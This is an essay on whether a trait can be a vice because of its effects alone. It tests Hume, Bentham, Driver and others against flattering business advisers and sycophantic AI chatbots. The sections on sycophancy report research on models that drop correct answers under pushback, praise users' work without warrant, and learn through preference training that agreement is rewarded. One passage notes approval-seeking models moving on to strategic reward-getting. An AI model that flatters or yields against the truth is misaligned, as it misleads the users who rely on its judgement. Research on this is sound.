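# Vice without a bad motive: consequence-based accounts and sycophantic AI models

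## What does it mean to call a trait a vice because of its effects?

A vice is a bad trait, such as cruelty, greed, arrogance or closed-mindedness. Philosophers agree on most examples but disagree about what makes them bad. Many, in a tradition going back to Aristotle, point to what the person wants, intends and understands. Others hold consequence-based accounts, judging a trait by its effects, so someone who means well can still have a vice. David Hume gave an early argument of this kind about moral character, and some recent philosophers make a similar argument about traits that keep people from knowing things. AI chatbots that flatter their users are a new test case, since a chatbot may have no motives.

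Suppose two advisers help people open small businesses. When clients ask whether a plan will work, both advisers praise it warmly, whether or not it deserves praise. One is greedy and does this because happy clients come back and pay again. The other is kind and wants people to feel good about something they have worked hard on. They give the same clients the same answers, word for word, and the same businesses fail a year later. Do both advisers have a vice?

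Most people will probably condemn the greedy adviser quickly and hesitate over the kind one. A chatbot that gives the same answers to the same people earns no fee, and whether it wishes anyone well is unclear at best. If the kind adviser's good motive was the reason to hesitate, that reason no longer applies, but there is also no bad motive to condemn.

All three have a disposition to flatter, meaning a lasting tendency to do so in certain conditions. One flattering answer would not be enough to show this. In *Uneasy Virtue*, a defence of the consequence-based approach to moral character, Driver (2001) points out that the idea of a disposition already includes reliability, but only within limits, so a fishing rod that snaps under a steamroller was still resilient.

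The two human advisers may not share one disposition. If honesty began to pay better, the greedy adviser would become honest and the kind one would carry on. If the kind adviser saw the failed bakeries, she might stop, but the greedy one would not. A motive is something an agent wants or cares about that moves it to act, and a difference in motive shows up as a difference in what agents would do if conditions changed. The advisers' tendencies match only in the conditions they actually meet. So anyone who infers that the advisers have the same vice because their tendencies have the same effects has already assumed that actual conditions are the ones that matter.

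Dolin (2025), in *Against Obstructivism*, explains Driver's distinction between evaluational internalism and evaluational externalism. Under internalism, a trait's quality depends on "factors internal to agency, such as motives or intentions". Under externalism, it depends on factors outside the agent, which for Driver, an externalist, are "actual (as opposed to intended) consequences". An externalist of her kind has to judge both advisers the same way, while an internalist can judge them differently.

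An internalist doesn't have to, though, because motives are only one part of a person's inner life. As Driver reads Aristotle, someone who gives to the poor in order to make money is not exercising kindness, so motive matters. But Aristotle also required practical wisdom, the good sense to see what a situation calls for. He compared natural good qualities without it to a powerful body that moves without sight and falls hard. The kind adviser is close to this description, so an Aristotelian could fault her judgement without faulting her motive. The externalist goes further and claims that her trait could be a vice even if nothing inside her were wrong.

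Intuitions conflict about whether a trait's effects can make it a vice. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?*, an essay in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, gives a case for each side. In one, someone gives money to a sister out of compassion and so keeps her addiction going, and the compassion does not make this a habit worth having. In the other, a devil repeatedly tries to hurt a woman named Sarah, and still seems vicious even though God turns every attempt to her benefit. According to the essay, intuitions conflict partly because we are asking both which dispositions to encourage in people generally, where effects matter most, and whether to credit or fault a particular person, where motives matter most. Nobody would train new advisers to do what the kind adviser does, but many people would still be reluctant to call her vicious.

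A motive can also help define a trait without being what makes the trait bad. According to the same essay, Driver accepts that generosity typically involves a desire to benefit others, but denies that virtue in general requires a good motive. Greed presumably has a defining motive too, since a person who doesn't want more is not greedy. An externalist can accept this and still hold that greed is bad only because of what greedy people do to the world.

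The effects come in two kinds. When the bakery fails, the client loses her savings, which is the kind of harm that moral vice concerns. But she also left the office with a false belief about her plan. An epistemic vice is a trait, attitude or way of thinking that is bad with respect to knowledge or true belief. The philosopher Quassim Cassam, in *The Anatomy of Vice* (2019), calls his account obstructivism because he takes such vices to be obstacles to knowledge. He notes that "vice" comes from the Latin *vitium*, a fault or defect, so an epistemic vice need not involve anything evil.

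A trait can have one kind of bad effect without the other. Flattering a retired man about his watercolours may make him happy while leaving him with a false opinion of them. An adviser who enjoys humiliating people with the truth spreads knowledge but also makes people miserable. In the business case, the client is the one who is ignorant, and either adviser may know that the plan is hopeless. The flattery still belongs to the epistemic domain, because Cassam counts obstacles to sharing knowledge as well as obstacles to gaining and keeping it.

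### Motive, blame and criticism

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a trait can be a vice without a bad motive, that it can be a vice without deserving blame, and that it can be a vice without deserving criticism of any kind. The case of the chatbot depends heavily on which of these are true.

The claim about motive is about what makes a trait bad. In Cassam's example, closed-minded people want firm answers and dislike confusion. That desire is hardly wicked, and it is far from obvious that it makes closed-mindedness bad.

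Blame brings in something else. For a trait to be blameworthy, on Cassam's view, its owner must be responsible for it and have some control over it. One can drop the demand for a bad motive and still insist on this. Perhaps the kind adviser could easily have found out what became of her clients and never bothered; then her motive is fine and she is to blame anyway. It works the other way round too: a man brought up by bigots may have hateful motives and very little responsibility for having them. Driver discusses Phineas Gage, a reliable and likeable man who became untrustworthy after an injury to the frontal lobes of his brain. She regards him as genuinely vicious, though we might not blame him for becoming so. (This is a narrower concession than it may look. She excuses the way he acquired the trait, which leaves open whether he deserved blame for what he did with it.)

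Cassam uses "reprehensible" for a trait that deserves at least some criticism because it reflects badly on the person who has it. This criticism doesn't require blame. A deeply arrogant man may not be to blame for his arrogance, but we can still criticise him for it. Cassam still holds that every intellectual vice merits some criticism, even if only a little. He imagines a person whom acute insomnia makes forgetful and inattentive. The forgetfulness gets in the way of knowledge, but nobody could reasonably criticise the sufferer for it, so Cassam denies that it is a vice. Dolin finds a similar condition in Driver's remarks on the intellect, where Driver counts narrow-mindedness as a vice but not stupidity that a person cannot help.

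Blame is one form of criticism, so anyone who says that a trait can be a vice without being open to criticism must also say that it can be a vice without being open to blame. The reverse does not follow. Cassam, for example, holds that a vice must be open to criticism but not necessarily to blame. So even if a vice needs no bad motive, the chatbot's flattery may not qualify as one. If Cassam is right, the flattery could mislead a great many people and still resemble insomnia more than arrogance, unless it in some sense reflects badly on the chatbot.

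### Sycophancy in language models

Chatbots run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Sycophancy in such a model is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what truth or good advice supports. This definition describes behaviour, so a reader can apply it to transcripts without deciding what, if anything, the model wants. Much of the research also defines sycophancy by behaviour. For instance, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) broadly defines it as agreeing with users even when agreement is not warranted.

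In an early set of tests, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) put questions to five AI assistants and then objected to the answers: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the models, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also commented more warmly on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when the user hinted at liking or having written them. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Developers have long since replaced these models, but it still makes sense to test for sycophancy by keeping the question or poem fixed, changing what the user seems to want to hear, and checking whether the reply changes.

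Sycophancy may not be a single disposition, so anyone who calls it a vice may have to specify which kind they mean. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But the experts differed considerably over which of 24 listed behaviours count as sycophancy. They gave the highest rating to dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back, and they readily counted unwarranted praise. They rated quieter forms of deference to the user as a person, such as leaving out feedback that might hurt, close to neutral on average. Two standard tests place Google's Gemini at opposite ends of their rankings, because one measures giving in on facts and the other measures things like emotional validation. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that agreement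 and praise are separable inside the models, so that researchers can increase or reduce one without changing the other.

Training on human approval can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of replies, and a second program, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with the preference model. If people sometimes prefer agreement to correction, the preference model learns that too. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, although truthfulness also helped. The preference model behind Claude 2 rated a persuasive reply that endorsed a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated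 a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the flattering reply higher in 45% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for this process, in which the preference model learns a rule of thumb that agreement is good and further training amplifies it. Human approval is probably not the only cause. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell as they optimised harder, and that some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training likely contribute. Still, 88.7% of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause.

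### The dispute over the word

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, would replace the word "sycophantic" with "complacent", mainly because of what "sycophantic" implies about motive. A sycophant, they argue, fawns on someone important to gain an advantage, and language models have no interests to advance. They trace the word to the Greek *sykophántēs*, a malicious informer, and find that through every change of meaning it has named somebody who acts for a purpose. They also worry that calling models sycophantic may lead people to blame the model and overlook the developers who chose what to reward.

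They are largely right about ordinary English. Ye and colleagues likewise report that dictionaries tie the word to insincere, self-interested praise of the powerful. By that standard the greedy adviser is a sycophant, but the kind adviser is not, even though she is human. Early writing on AI kept some of this meaning. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a 2021 description by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which sycophants aim to please you in the moment, or to follow your orders to the letter, and don't care about the later consequences.

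In ordinary use, "complacent" also suggests a state of mind, self-satisfaction, though Germani and Spitale themselves say that modern English turned it into a word for epistemic or moral laxity. They have to remove the mental part before the word fits a machine. Ye and colleagues do the same with "sycophantic", using it for a pattern in what models produce and assuming nothing about intent, which they say researchers usually cannot observe. Complacency is also passive, a failure to object, so the word doesn't fit a model that volunteers lavish praise for a mediocre poem. Germani and Spitale deny that "complacent" describes the models' "character", but laxity is still a fault. They have replaced a fault that requires a motive with one that doesn't, and internalists and externalists disagree about whether a fault of the second kind can be a vice.

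They also give too little argument for their confidence that models have no purposes. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had learned to seek approval in simple settings went on to use more strategic ways of getting reward. These results hardly prove that models have motives in the sense that matters for vice, but they are a reason not to settle the question just by choosing a word.

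Defining sycophancy by behaviour leaves open whether it is a vice. If the definition included a self-interested motive, no model without motives could be sycophantic, and its flattery would be ruled out as a vice by definition. A definition can also beg the question in the other direction. Ye and colleagues report that a California bill, SB 1119, treats a chatbot as excessively sycophantic when its behaviour is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". That may be sensible in a law meant to prevent harm, but if a philosopher who thinks effects make a trait a vice used this definition, they would come close to assuming that sycophancy is one.

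*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy partly by its possible effects. It counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives some cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a needed correction. Most of that damage is in the reply itself, but praise and reassurance must also be capable of misguiding the user.

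The behavioural definition also contains a value judgment, because "beyond what truth or good advice supports" marks the reply as faulty. But a faulty reply may not affect anyone. A user can dismiss the praise for her bakery plan or show the plan to her accountant, and researchers have to study users to find out how often they do this.

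## Which moral theories count a trait as a vice without a bad motive?

Evidence about how sycophancy affects users bears on whether it is a vice only if a trait's effects can make it a vice. David Hume, Jeremy Bentham and Julia Driver all thought they can, but they disagreed about how much of a person's psychology to consider as well, with Driver considering the least.

### Hume on useful and agreeable qualities

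In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume holds that personal merit consists entirely in mental qualities that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others. Industry is useful to the person who has it, justice is useful to others, cheerfulness is agreeable to the cheerful person, and wit is agreeable to the company. Hume imagines a son-in-law called Cleanthes, whom four acquaintances praise in turn for fair dealing, hard work at the law, lively conversation, and staying calm through misfortunes. They praise even his humanity because it assures people of fair and kind treatment.

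Hume then applies the test to traits that some religious traditions admire. He argues that celibacy, fasting, self-denial, silence, solitude and the other "monkish virtues" don't make anyone richer, more valuable to society, better company or happier alone. They also "stupify the understanding and harden the heart, obscure the fancy and sour the temper", so he counts them as vices. This harm is essential to the argument, because a useless but harmless habit, such as collecting string, would have no merit, but it is hard to see why it would be a vice.

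A monk may fast only to please God. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* points out that this motive may well be a good one and that Hume doesn't criticise it. Hume condemns habits like fasting for what they do to the monk and the people around him, though he also thinks the monk is mistaken, since he blames superstition for the belief that such habits are virtues. He is even blunter about drink, writing that if strong liquor harmed health and mind no more than air or water does, drinking without limit would not be "a whit more vicious or blameable".

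Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* seems to contradict this. He writes that virtuous actions "derive their merit only from virtuous motives" and are merely signs of those motives. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* quotes the line as evidence that Hume was not, in the end, a consequentialist about virtue. But the two books may fit together. In *Treatise III*, Hume also holds that an action counts as virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality in the person's mind. So when he ties merit to motives, he is telling us to judge the person's character and not the single act. He explains what makes a character good or bad in the *Enquiry*. On this reading, greedy acts are bad because they come from greed, and greed is bad because of its effects, so Hume can judge motives without needing any motive to be bad in itself.

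This makes the case of the two business advisers harder for him than it first appears. If he judges the quality behind the flattery, he must judge greed in one adviser and kindness in the other, and kindness is generally useful. He could call the kind adviser's flattery an unfortunate by-product of a good quality. Or he could say that she has a narrower, harmful quality, such as a readiness to soothe people whatever the consequences. We can't tell from his test how finely to divide a character into qualities.

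Hume noticed that people say of someone, in "a kind way of blame", that he is too good, meaning that he carries his attention to others beyond proper bounds. We still like benevolence when it is no longer useful, so Hume concluded that usefulness cannot be the whole of its merit. Driver (2001), in her chapter *A Consequentialist Theory of Virtue*, suggests instead that benevolence is a virtue because it generally does good, even though it occasionally fails to. That may be right about benevolence in general, but it is less help with an adviser whose kindness does none of her clients any good.

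Flattery is also hard to classify under Hume's test. It is agreeable to the person who hears it, and Hume counts affability and good manners as merits, but it can also lead that person to lose her savings. Because Hume joins "useful" and "agreeable" with an "or", it is unclear how the test applies to a quality that is both agreeable and harmful.

Hume can partly answer this problem. He writes that virtue requires giving up a pleasure only for ample compensation later, and that the only trouble it involves is "just calculation" and a steady preference for the greater happiness. A client who trades her savings for one pleasant afternoon has calculated badly, or the adviser has kept her from calculating at all. Hume also thinks that someone who calls a man vicious, and not merely his own enemy, expects everybody to agree, and so has to consider the man's qualities as any spectator would. He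 remarks that a person who esteems him "flatters my vanity", and he treats such feelings as too private to be a basis for morals. The client's pleasure in hearing her plan praised is private in this way. A stranger watching the meeting would not share it and might well see that the plan would fail.

Not everyone agrees that usefulness is Hume's final standard. Davie (1999), in *Hume on Monkish Virtues*, questions whether Hume's attack on the monks is fully consistent with the rest of his philosophy. *What's Wrong with Monkish Virtues?* argues that consensus decides controversial cases for Hume, and that usefulness matters only indirectly, through its influence on people. If so, Hume has a weaker case against flattery. If nearly everyone enjoyed flattery and nobody traced the failed bakeries back to it, the consensus might well be that flattery was good manners.

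### Bentham on motives and dispositions

In chapter X of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham argues that no kind of motive is bad in itself. He holds that a motive is ultimately a pleasure or a pain that moves someone to act, and that pleasure and the avoidance of pain are both good in themselves. We can therefore call motives good or bad only because of their effects. He applies this even to malice, arguing that the pleasure of seeing an enemy suffer is good when considered apart from its consequences.

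Bentham thinks this can sound absurd partly because of the words we use for motives. Words like "lust" and "avarice" name a motive and condemn it at the same time, so the motive seems obviously bad. In his example, a boy reads an improving book, spins a top and then lets a mad ox loose in a crowd. People might call the first motive good and the last abominable, yet the boy may have acted from curiosity every time.

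In Chapter XI, Bentham treats dispositions as convenient fictions for describing what is lasting in a person's frame of mind. A disposition, too, is good or bad according to its effects on the happiness of the community. A man has a mischievous disposition if, whatever his motives, he is more likely to do or intend things that apparently tend to cause harm than things that apparently tend to do good. The word "apparently" matters because Bentham infers the disposition from what the person intended. He defends this by arguing that people mostly bring about what they intend, and that someone who intends mischief once is likely to intend it again.

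So Bentham still requires a bad intention, but not a bad motive. The greedy adviser has a mischievous disposition if he knows the plans are hopeless, even though wanting money is in itself no worse than wanting anything else. The kind adviser probably doesn't have one if she thinks she is only cheering people up, but her good motive won't excuse her if she can see that her clients will lose their savings.

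In *Consequentialism and Virtue*, Hartman and Bronson describe a very simple view on which a trait is a vice if and only if its consequences are bad, in a sense each theory has to specify. They say that the ideas of some philosophers, including Bentham and Hume, resemble this view to varying degrees. Bentham defines bad consequences partly in terms of what the agent intends.

### Driver and the virtues of ignorance

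Driver drops the requirement of a bad intention as well. As Hartman and Bronson report, she counts a character trait as a virtue if, in the actual world, it systematically does more good than bad. On the parallel definition, a vice systematically produces more bad than good. Good here means social flourishing, which she doesn't fully define. The word "systematically" excludes flukes. When the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected that traits don't typically cause behaviour, Driver retreated to the weaker claim that a trait makes a difference to what happens.

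This standard is easy to meet. Hartman and Bronson object that it makes nearly every character trait either a virtue or a vice, although virtues are supposed to be excellences. The objection seems weaker for vices, since people readily speak of minor ones. For example, a habit of interrupting that does slightly more harm than good is a plausible minor vice.

Driver's best-known argument for the view concerns what she calls virtues of ignorance. She argues against the idea, which she traces to Aristotle, that virtue requires seeing things as they are. On his view, a just person must know what she is doing under the right description, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character. Someone who happens to help has not acted generously, just as someone who lifts an arm and happens to hit a switch has not intentionally turned on the light. If Aristotle is right, no virtue can consist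 in ignorance or depend on it.

Driver thinks that several familiar virtues involve ignorance. In her view, a modest person underestimates her own worth to a limited extent. Someone who knew exactly how good she was and talked it down would only be acting modest. A person with blind charity doesn't notice other people's defects and concentrates on their good qualities. Trust can mean overlooking evidence that a friend is lying, and impulsive courage can mean failing to realize that one is in danger. People value these traits because they think the traits make a person morally better. If they are right, and Driver has described the traits correctly, then knowledge cannot be a requirement for virtue in general.

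The case of Huck Finn, the hero of Mark Twain's novel, extends the argument from facts to moral beliefs. Huck knows he is helping a slave, Jim, to escape, but he believes this is wrong and he ought to turn Jim in. His sympathy stops him, and he feels very guilty about it. Driver still counts his sympathy as a virtue, so on her account a virtuous person need not believe he is doing right.

The final step is an inference to the best explanation. According to Driver, modesty, honesty, justice and the trait Huck shows all systematically do good, though they don't all involve accurate beliefs. If their good effects are what make them virtues, it is natural to think that bad effects make other traits vices, and that neither virtue nor vice requires a particular state of mind.

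Driver's conclusion is much broader than the examples support. They show at most that virtue doesn't require knowledge or correct moral belief, not that it can exist without a good motive. They are also all examples of virtue. To show in the same way that a vice requires nothing bad in a person's psychology, Driver would need a trait that everyone calls a vice in someone with decent motives and sound judgement. Phineas Gage, whose brain injury made him untrustworthy, isn't such an example, because his case shows only that someone can acquire a vice involuntarily.

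The philosopher Michael Slote objected that the examples depend on a good motive that we assume without noticing. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* treats this as the most important objection to Driver's argument. Blind charity seems admirable if it comes from a tendency to see the best in people, but not if it comes from never paying them much attention. Huck seems admirable because he wants to help his friend. If he had hidden Jim out of spite, we would no longer approve of him, even though all his mistaken beliefs would be the same.

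Driver can answer that the motive matters because it makes the good effects dependable. A spiteful Huck would protect Jim only as long as doing so annoyed the people he wanted to annoy. Hartman and Bronson say, roughly, that on her view good intentions are still an important part of many virtues because they reliably bring about good consequences. But this explains our approval only where good motives and good effects go together, so a selfish motive that dependably does good is a harder case for her.

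In her book, Driver accepted what her theory implies about that case. She cited Bernard Mandeville, the eighteenth-century writer who argued that private selfishness can benefit the public, and allowed that a self-interested motive that produced good for others would be part of a virtue. O'Neill then objected that this might make the novelist Ayn Rand right that selfishness is a virtue. Driver replied in 2004 that the good effects of selfishness would have to be systematic and outweigh the bad ones. She granted that selfishness could turn out to be a virtue, but called the empirical claims this would require "wildly implausible".

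*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* finds cases of selfish people who consistently behave well more plausible than Driver does. Where a society rewards good behavior and punishes bad behavior, a thoroughly selfish person who is good at looking after her long-term interests will consistently behave well. The standard example is Kant's grocer, who treats his customers honestly because honesty is good for business, and few people would call him virtuous for it. Driver's reply therefore depends on how well a particular society happens to align self-interest with the public good.

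The essay also argues that Driver departs from her own account by admitting that good motives have a value of their own. It cites her claim that even if good intentions ensured better consequences, traits that do good without them could still be virtues, and that only people with a maximising standard would reserve the word for the best traits. This looks like a misreading. In her example, the traits with good intentions are best because they have better consequences, which is consistent with her consequence-based account.

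### The Humean argument and the missing half

The essay rejects Driver's argument but offers another one for consequentialism, drawn from Hume. Helpfulness is good, and parents should teach it to their children, presumably because it relieves distress and improves the lives of the people helped. Hardly anyone would say it is good because it comes from a good motive. A virtue has to be at least a disposition worth cultivating, so it has to have good consequences. This argument doesn't depend on our reactions to modest people or to Huck, so Slote's objection doesn't affect it.

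It also proves less than Driver wants, and the essay stops well short of her theory. The essay concludes that objective reasons, chiefly consequences, determine which kinds of behaviour we should encourage, but that a person has the corresponding virtue only if her motives are in line with those reasons. A helpful person is virtuous if she helps because of what it does for others. She doesn't have to recognise this as a moral reason, so Huck counts as virtuous. A grocer who wants profit but would not harm anyone to get it is minimally decent, neither virtuous nor vicious. Jane is disposed to pursue her own interests whether or not anybody gets hurt, and the essay calls her vicious even if her interests never conflict with anyone else's and she never does any harm.

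Bad effects can therefore keep a trait from being a virtue, whatever the motive, but that doesn't settle whether they can make it a vice. The essay describes a parent who beats her children, without wanting to, because she believes, like nearly everyone of her time, that responsible parents must. Her disposition is not a virtue, but the essay doesn't call it a vice, and a footnote raises the possibility that a blameless person cannot have one. The kind adviser is in much the same position. Hume would probably have counted the adviser's habit as a vice, like the monk's, because it does real damage. But the argument about helpfulness shows only that nobody should cultivate it.

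The essay's clearest case of a fault without a bad motive is a minor one. Mrs Malaprop, a character from an eighteenth-century comedy, keeps offending people, however much she may want to be tactful. The essay argues that kindness takes skill too, in reply to the possible objection that tact is a social skill with little to do with morality. Its example is a friend, presumably well-meaning, who tried to console a widow by telling her that she would soon be reunited with her husband. The essay again leaves open whether one such remark, or even a lifetime of them, amounts to a vice or only to the lack of a virtue.

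### Malice that always fails and envy that never shows

Driver's definition requires a vice to have bad effects, so malice without bad effects isn't a vice. Hartman and Bronson retell a story from the philosopher Ben Bradley about a man named Lucky, the only malicious person in his world. He sneezes when he tries to insult people, birds block his bullets, and everyone takes his internet trolling as irony, so his malice never does any harm. Most people would find it hard to accept that his malice is not a vice.

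Lucky has to be the only malicious person because Driver judges a trait by what it does in everyone who has it. If other people were malicious too, she could call his malice a vice because theirs does harm. She could say the same about the devil whose attempts to hurt Sarah always benefit her, as long as other malicious agents meet less resistance. For any remaining cases, she is prepared to say that luck is a "fact of life" in morality as elsewhere.

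Hartman and Bronson prefer Bradley's repair, which counts what a trait would do if circumstances were slightly different. On this view Lucky is vicious, since the birds could easily have flown somewhere else. But the devil, if he were the only malicious being in his world, might still have no vice, because God thwarts him every time and would presumably do so in slightly different circumstances too.

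Bentham can easily condemn both, because both intend harm. Hume can probably condemn them as well. He wrote in the *Treatise* that "virtue in rags is still virtue", meaning that we esteem a character fitted to do good even when misfortune prevents it from doing any. By the same reasoning, malice that never succeeds is still a vice. Of the three, only Driver has serious trouble with Lucky, because her account considers neither his intentions nor what his character is fitted to do.

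A person who envies a colleague and never shows it may not be trying to do harm. Hume's test can still count this envy as a vice, because it considers whether a trait is useful or agreeable to the person who has it, and envy usually makes that person miserable. Driver can say something similar, because she treats the difference between traits that are good for others and traits that are good for their possessor as largely a matter of words.

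Secret pleasure in other people's misfortunes is a harder case than envy, because the person enjoys it. Suppose the person has locked-in syndrome, which leaves them conscious but almost completely paralysed, so they cannot act on the feeling. Driver has no bad effects to point to. Hume's test even seems to count in the pleasure's favour, since it is agreeable to one person and harms nobody. Bentham would say the pleasure is good while it lasts. Many people would still think something is wrong with the character of a person who spends the day enjoying the thought of other people's accidents.

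One possible response is to deny that public moral standards should apply to private mental life, a view that *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* attributes to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. On that view, there is no vice here for a theory to miss. The essay defends Nagel's view to some extent but argues that it goes too far. It allows that a vice can exist without bad consequences or any desire for them, but adds that such vices, if they are vices at all, would be minor compared with those of people who have no commitment to avoiding harm. Driver might reasonably accept this, since a theory that misses only minor vices could still be right about most of the serious ones.

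### Hurka's account and Russell's compromise

Thomas Hurka's account in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) deals with malice and hidden pleasure much more easily. Hurka begins with things that are good or bad in themselves, such as pleasure and pain. Virtues are fitting attitudes to these things, such as wanting other people's happiness for its own sake, and are themselves good. Vices are unfitting attitudes and are themselves bad. They include loving what is bad, as in malice, not caring about what is good, and caring about a small good much more than a large one. Lucky is vicious because he wants people to suffer, even though they never do.

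A consequentialist about right and wrong action can accept all of this, but Hartman and Bronson point out that someone who rejects consequentialism can too. They therefore don't count Hurka's account as essentially consequentialist. On Hurka's account, the attitude makes a trait a vice, regardless of the trait's effects on the world.

On Hurka's view, whether the kind adviser has a vice depends on what she cares about. If she values her clients' pleasure this afternoon more than their savings next year, she has a vice of disproportion, even though wanting people to be happy is a good motive. But if she cares about everything in the right proportion and is mistaken about how many bakeries a small town can support, she has no vice, however many clients she ruins. Anyone who thinks that Mrs Malaprop's good intentions don't settle the matter will probably find this view too generous.

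In *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007), Luke Russell tries to keep both ideas. He agrees with Driver that virtue in general doesn't require a rich psychology, but denies that a trait must have good effects to be a virtue. He holds that a trait is a virtue if it is valuable either for its effects or in itself. If we treat vice the same way, the monk's fasting is a vice because of its effects, and Lucky's malice is a vice because it is bad in itself.

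A drawback of Russell's account is that one trait can be both a virtue and a vice. The kind adviser's wish to make people happy may be good in itself, but it has ruined several of them. Russell considers the alternative that "virtue" has two unrelated meanings, as "bank" does, but he finds this ad hoc, since everything we call a virtue is a good character trait of some sort. He admits that his account is messy. He thinks this would be a problem only if virtue were tightly connected to right action, and that there are independent reasons to deny that it is. This seems a fair defence, but someone who asks whether the kind adviser has a vice may want to know whether the good or the bad in her trait matters more, and Russell doesn't explain how to weigh them.

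### Ordinary judgements about Pat

Much of this debate appeals to what most people would say about a case. Feltz and Cokely (2013), in *Virtue or consequences*, tested such judgments in four experiments. Participants read about Pat, who had a character trait that the researchers deliberately left unnamed. In different versions, the trait led to good results 100%, 51%, 10% or 0% of the time, and to bad results otherwise. The good results included people trusting Pat and feeling protected, and the bad ones included people feeling humiliated and unsafe. Participants then rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that Pat's trait was a virtue. They agreed more strongly when the trait led to good results more often.

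An internalist could reply that participants were guessing Pat's state of mind from the consequences. If Pat knew about the humiliation and carried on, that would suggest a bad attitude. So the researchers told a new group that Pat was often unaware of the consequences, through no fault of Pat's own, and found the same pattern. They then specified the motive, telling some participants that the trait made Pat want to help others and telling others that it made Pat indifferent to others. In both versions, Pat was never aware of the consequences. Neither group's judgements fit what an internalist would predict. Participants' own personalities explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in each of these experiments.

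Feltz and Cokely conclude that neither pure internalism nor pure externalism captures ordinary judgements about virtue, but that external factors are vastly more important than internal ones. Hartman and Bronson think this could help consequentialists explain away the intuition that virtue requires a good motive. The experiment may be weak support for that, because its scenarios gave exact percentages for the results and only a few words about the motive, which could easily have drawn attention to the results. The worse of the two motives was also only indifference, so the experiment gives little evidence of how people would judge someone like Lucky.

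Motives may also matter more when people judge actions. In earlier work, Cokely and Feltz described two hospital workers who each witness ten medical errors, in a hospital that must close for a week for every error reported. John calculates that the best consequences and the right moral rule both favour reporting one error. William reports all ten because he is just and honest. Participants rated whose action was morally better on a scale from 1 (John) to 7 (William), and the average was 5.29. This is only weak evidence about motives, because the two men also did different things, and some participants may have thought that a hospital worker should report every error.

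The version of Pat who wants to help, does nothing but harm and never finds out is very close to the kind adviser. But the main limitation of the Pat experiments as evidence about vice is that participants rated only whether the trait was a virtue, and a person can deny that a trait is a virtue without thinking that it is a vice.

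## How are a trait's effects to be counted?

Feltz and Cokely told their participants how often Pat's trait led to good results, but frequency is only part of what matters. A trait that leads to good results 51% of the time can do much more harm than good if the bad results are serious enough. A trait can also do more good than harm but less good than another trait its owner might have had. Anyone who judges traits by their effects therefore has to decide how to count those effects.

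Hartman and Bronson list twelve questions that a complete consequence-based account must answer, and about half of them concern counting. They ask, for example, whether distant effects count as well as immediate ones, whether a trait must do better than other traits or only do more good than bad, and whether to use the total good or the average. Driver answers most of these questions, though not the last.

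### "Systematically" and "in the actual world"

Driver requires a virtue to do good "systematically", so one person's record doesn't determine whether a trait is a virtue. Driver considers someone whose nastiness happens to make other people happy. Nastiness still isn't a virtue, because it doesn't have that effect across the population. Likewise, a generous man whose gifts all go astray still has a virtue, as long as generosity usually does good where he lives.

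What someone would have done can also matter. In one of Driver's examples, Andrea would have tried to save a drowning child if her ankle had not been broken. She deserves some credit for courage, because the injury only stopped her from showing a disposition she already had. Lady Catherine de Bourgh, in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, claims that she would have been a great musician if she had learned. Driver grants her at most an undeveloped talent, because a world in which she plays well is very different from ours. These comparisons help show which dispositions a person has, but Driver still judges whether courage is a virtue by its effects in our world.

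She considered a wider test, on which a virtue would have to do good under normal circumstances, meaning in possible worlds (complete ways things could have gone) very close to ours. She worried that favouring nearby worlds was arbitrary, although she admitted that one could say the same about favouring our own. Her argument for the narrower test was practical. We judge people's characters partly to find out whom we can rely on to do good, and she thought events in other worlds have little bearing on that.

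Driver counts all of a trait's actual effects, including long-term ones, so if generosity slowly undermined the people it helped, it would not be a virtue, even if everybody thought it was. She also allows a trait to be a virtue in one context and not in another, and she draws the boundaries between contexts wherever is useful. Aggression, for example, may have been a virtue in prehistoric times. On her account, an adviser's flattery could be a vice before anyone could know it, and could stop being one if clients learned to ignore praise.

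### Benevolence and malice in the wrong world

Calder (2007), in *Against Consequentialist Theories of Virtue and Vice*, objects that if a trait's status depends on its effects, as it does on theories like Bentham's and Driver's, then benevolence would be a vice and malice a virtue in some circumstances. He regards this as a conceptual problem, presumably because anyone who understands what malice is already knows that it is a vice. He also objects that these theories don't tell us what virtues and vices are like in themselves, and he thinks Aristotle and Hurka do better.

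Driver had already discussed a world of this kind in her book. She imagines a generous man, Joe, whose every act of generosity an evil demon turns to harm. The demon does the same to all the other generous people in Joe's world, so his generosity fails systematically, and the qualifier "systematically" doesn't help to count it as a virtue. Driver admits that denying Joe has a virtue seems strongly counterintuitive, but her final definition still implies that he lacks one. She accepts that generosity which goes wrong on a large scale is not a virtue, even if it would do good in a nearby possible world.

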